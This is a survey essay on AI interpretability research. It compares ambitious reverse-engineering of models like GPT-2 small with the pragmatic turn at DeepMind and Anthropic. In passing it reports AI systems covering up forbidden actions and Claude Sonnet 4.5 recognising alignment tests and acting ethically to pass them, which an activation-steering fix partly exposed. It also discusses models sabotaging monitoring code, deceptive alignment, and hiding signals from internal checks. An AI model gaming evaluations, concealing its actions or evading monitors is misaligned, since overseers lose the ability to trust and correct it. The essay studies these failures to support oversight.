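Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI systems, which will probably look very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. By contrast, people who fix software by switching settings on and off until an error disappears don't know when it will come back. Experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support this, because the internal signals that kept working on changed inputs were mostly ones the model used. However, only correct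 explanations have this advantage, as Drori's misleading pronoun circuits showed.

Gao thinks researchers can measure whether they are getting closer to full understanding of a model, even without a watertight definition of it. AI companies have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence. Gao's essay proposes two kinds of measure, estimated activations and causal scrubbing. Existing methods score zero on the strictest versions, so they have plenty of room to improve.

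Gao proposes starting from sparse training, which has so far produced small circuits for narrow Python tasks. Researchers would design better measures of interpretability and use them to improve their models until they had an interpretable GPT-1. GPT-1, GPT-2's 2018 predecessor, is about as large as GPT-2 small, so the next step would presumably be the larger GPT-2 models. Gao expects an interpretable GPT-1 to contain recurring patterns that would make the next model easier to interpret. Gao also admits that randomly chosen neurons and connections in today's sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that full understanding may be impossible.

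### How much would a person have to know?

A commenter on Gao's essay asks what "full understanding" means. It might mean that a particular person could answer any question about the model without handing the work to another system. The commenter calls this unattainable, because models absorb more detail about the world than any human can hold in mind.

Even GPT-2 small is too big to memorise, but people might still answer questions about it by looking things up, as engineers do with airliner manuals. Describing each neuron in 20 words would take about 737,000 words, more than *War and Peace*, and would leave out how the neurons interact.

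Under this weaker goal, a person can spend as long as they like on one specific question. According to the reply, a perfect answer still requires all the detail, because the person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it.

How much an incomplete account of the model matters depends on the question. Running GPT-2 small is enough to find out what it predicts after a given sentence. But an account of 35 of its attention heads can't establish that it will never do a certain thing, because the other 109 might interfere on some unusual input. The parts left out can matter a lot. For example, the six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" failed once an adversary controlled the rest of the model.

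The objection is weaker for sparse models. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 32 connections that are not part of the circuit, so a reader can list every route by which something hidden could directly affect them. By comparison, a single neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, and each applies to a channel that all the earlier layers have written to. Listing the connections in a sparse model is still only a start, because each leads back to other parts with connections of their own.

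A third possibility is to look for good arguments that fall short of proof. The reply's author used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. In GPT-2 small, researchers have explained much of what one such head does and part of the self-repair, but each explanation took a separate investigation, and nobody knows how many more such effects there are.

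The reply also questions why anyone would call this last version "ambitious". Its author likes most of the same research projects and thinks many are more likely than the alternatives to apply to very different future systems. The two sides disagree more about the stated goal than about what to try next.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a correct explanation for every small region of the data even if no single explanation is correct for the whole. That could be enough for prediction, provided they could tell which region a new input belonged to and the explanations agreed where regions met. Researchers can't yet establish either of these for GPT-2 small. Inputs near the edge of a region would be obvious ones to keep testing.

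### Why two laboratories changed course

Four days before Gao's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had largely given up the same goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now works on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. The team starts with an ultimate goal, such as keeping future models from detecting that they are being tested, then picks a proxy task that can be measured on current models and should track progress towards that goal.

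Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved their scores, but could not say what a lower reconstruction error allowed anyone to do. It learned more when it switched to practical tasks. The researchers had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda said that autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers did not know what was happening in a model. He said that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

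This is a disagreement with Gao about measurement. Gao's measures test whether an explanation is faithful, while a proxy task tests whether a technique is useful. A technique can be useful even if its users understand very little, so success on proxy tasks would not help much in predicting GPT-2 small's behaviour from its weights. But Gao's strictest measures cannot yet show which method is better.

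Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but they don't rule it out or ask others to stop. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking for a route to impact steers people away from basic discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, argues that work on internals takes more resources than behavioural methods but has to beat them on the same measure, so the work that survives is whatever outperformed them, whether or not it produced any understanding. That seems a fair warning about how to read the results, although it doesn't show that the old approach would have done better.

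Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of detail.

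Part of the reason is that Anthropic has more to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Lindsey also expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a transcript with no signs of trouble is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

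Anthropic is still interested in internals and wants monitors that inspect activations directly, ways to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and a better idea of how training will shape future models. DeepMind's team still expects internal methods to help when a model does something suspicious. Nanda's example is a model that puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. It may have done so deliberately or out of confusion, and people are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous case for one or the other. Making that case for a single incident is a far smaller task than showing that a model contains no deception anywhere.

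The laboratories' reasons for the changes concern urgency, slow progress and the needs of very large models. Neither laboratory says it has shown that full understanding is impossible, so the changes are little evidence about whether someone could eventually explain a model with 124 million parameters. But fewer people at these companies will probably be trying.

### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

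Both *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Nanda's talk open with a case where a behavioural test stopped working and an internal method partly fixed it. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

The repair was simple. The researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt telling it that it was in a test with those on a prompt telling it that it was talking to a real user:

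v = activations for "test" − activations for "real user"

They then subtracted v from the model's activations during the alignment tests, so that it was less inclined to treat them as tests. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone. The vector v doesn't show how a model behaves, and the test of the unedited model was falsely reassuring. The 8% figure also depends on v representing little besides awareness of the test, since an edit that disturbed the model in other ways might change its behaviour too. The correction was only partial, so the true rate could be higher.

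Nanda points out that this required nothing close to a complete understanding of Sonnet 4.5. That is a good reason not to wait for full understanding, but it is weaker evidence that full understanding would have added nothing. With a better account, the researchers might have learned what else v changed.

Combining two imperfect checks helps most when they miss different faulty models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of faulty models and an internal check misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the two checks together miss 2%. But if every faulty model that passes the tests also passes the internal check, together they still miss 10%.

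A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that an internal check might get worse with use, because developers who train a model until the check stops detecting a problem may be teaching it to hide the signal. The commenter hopes that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of the problem, and that it might be harder for a model to evade. This argument concerns future systems, and no one has tested it on a fully understood model because none exists. The worry hardly applies to GPT-2 small, since its weights are fixed and researchers only read them.

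Barez and colleagues' main argument for examining a model's internals is that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping other goals. This applies to both training on human feedback and red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour. But Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk, and they treat when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

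Behavioural tests should be enough when the test inputs resemble real use, the failures that matter are common enough to appear in the tests, and the model behaves the same way when tested. For example, one can estimate how often GPT-2 small picks the right name in ordinary sentences by collecting such sentences and counting its correct answers. Internal evidence is enough on its own only when it yields a sound argument about every input in question, which researchers have produced for some very small networks.

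Internal analysis and behavioural tests can each reduce the work the other requires. Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict that the model would fail on very long lists, and a few runs confirmed the failure. A tester choosing Python programs at random might have needed a great many runs to find it. Without the confirming runs, the prediction would have rested on a simplified description of one part of the model.

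Even a perfect account of the weights would not give a failure rate on its own. For text that arrives with probability p(x), the rate is

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The weights determine what the model outputs, but p(x) depends on what people type. People also have to decide what counts as a failure. A perfect account could in principle replace the runs that measure f(x), but someone would still have to collect realistic inputs.

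### Who would do the understanding?

Spending ten minutes on each neuron in GPT-2 small would take a researcher about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. That is possible, but a description of how the model works would also have to cover which neurons interact and how, and there are 680 million pairs. Most researchers who still hope for a complete account therefore expect machines to do much of the analysis.

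Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. Goodfire's agent-written neuron descriptions are an early result of this kind. Others would train systems specifically to interpret models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both Gao and Nanda, argues that the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how models combine simple parts, and that the ambitious one is indirect and may be impossible. It suggests choosing a task that an AI assistant can do well only by learning about another model's internals, training the assistant on a lot of data, then making what it learns available to people.

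The example in that post is a Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder uses only this list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions about it. People can read the list to see what an answer relied on. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes a version with a list of 16 concepts, trained on about 100 million tokens of text.

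A decoder like this predicts behaviour only from activations, so it can't predict what GPT-2 small will do with a text until someone has run the model on it. The encoder and decoder are also neural networks that nobody has explained. Barez adds that a flat list of concepts leaves out how they combine, and that a system trained for accurate predictions may give explanations that sound right without helping anyone catch a mistake. Barez would judge explanations by whether they let an expert, such as a doctor using an AI for diagnosis, notice when something is wrong. An agent would then locate the error inside the model, correct it and check for side effects. This is a research plan and has no results yet.

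The strongest evidence from 2026 on such agents involves explanations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone:

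activation → text → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

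Rebuilding activations from text resembles Gao's test of written descriptions, except that the network reading the text is trained alongside the one writing it. Training could produce wording that lets the reading network rebuild the activations but misleads a person, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the writing network may describe thoughts the model never had. The benchmark doesn't settle this, because finding a planted flaw is easier to score than showing that a model has none.

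An account that only a machine can check may still be useful if people have good reason to trust the machine's method, just as they can trust a long calculation without following each step. ARC's explanations might be as unreadable as the weights, but an algorithm that people understand would turn them into estimates, which could be compared with sampling wherever sampling works. When one trained network writes the account and another judges it, the main reason to trust them is that they have been right before. That is behavioural evidence about the interpreter, so it may not hold for inputs nobody has tried.

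*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests that the assistant could also make claims that people can test. For example, an agent might study GPT-2 small's internals for a month and then predict that the model will fail on a certain kind of sentence. People could check this in seconds without knowing anything about the internals. A claim that no such sentence exists would be much harder to check, and would require either a proof or a lot of trust in the agent.

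### Would success carry over to larger models?

Researchers often hope that different models learn similar features and circuits, an idea called universality. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses. Gao's plan requires only that the patterns in a readable small model help people design methods for the next model, even if the circuits differ.

Some evidence suggests that different models share mechanisms. Heads that continue repeated sequences, copy suppression, and difficulty with very long lists have each been found in more than one kind of model. But most of these comparisons are between small models, and finding heads with the same function doesn't show that the rest of the circuit is the same. Even within GPT-2 small, two heads that both continue repeated sequences respond to different cues.

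The larger of Cammarata's image networks divided broad concepts among more specialised neurons, so small and large networks may not match one-to-one. An account of the small network would identify roughly the right subject but miss distinctions that the large one makes. Larger networks also have more to explain, as the neuron counts for the Gemma 3 family showed.

A bigger obstacle is that small models lack many of the behaviours people most want to predict. Nanda says that research on test awareness became possible only recently, when models became capable enough to show it. GPT-2 small may contain simple parts that such behaviour relies on, but it doesn't recognise tests, so studying it can't reveal how other models do.

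Behavioural tests have a similar problem across generations of models. Apollo Research, known for testing models for scheming, now gives such tests second priority. It writes in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo wants to study how trends such as longer training tasks and greater situational awareness shape behaviour. It still values tests as a source of hypotheses, and Nanda found sparse autoencoders useful for the same purpose.

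Researchers could test Gao's hope fairly directly. They could take a mechanism they understand in GPT-2 small, work out where it should fail, and write down which larger models should fail in the same way before running any of them. A forecaster who had seen only GPT-2 small's outputs would make a competing prediction. If the forecasts based on the mechanism were more accurate for models ten or a hundred times larger, researchers would have learned something from GPT-2 small's internals that they had not learned from its outputs.
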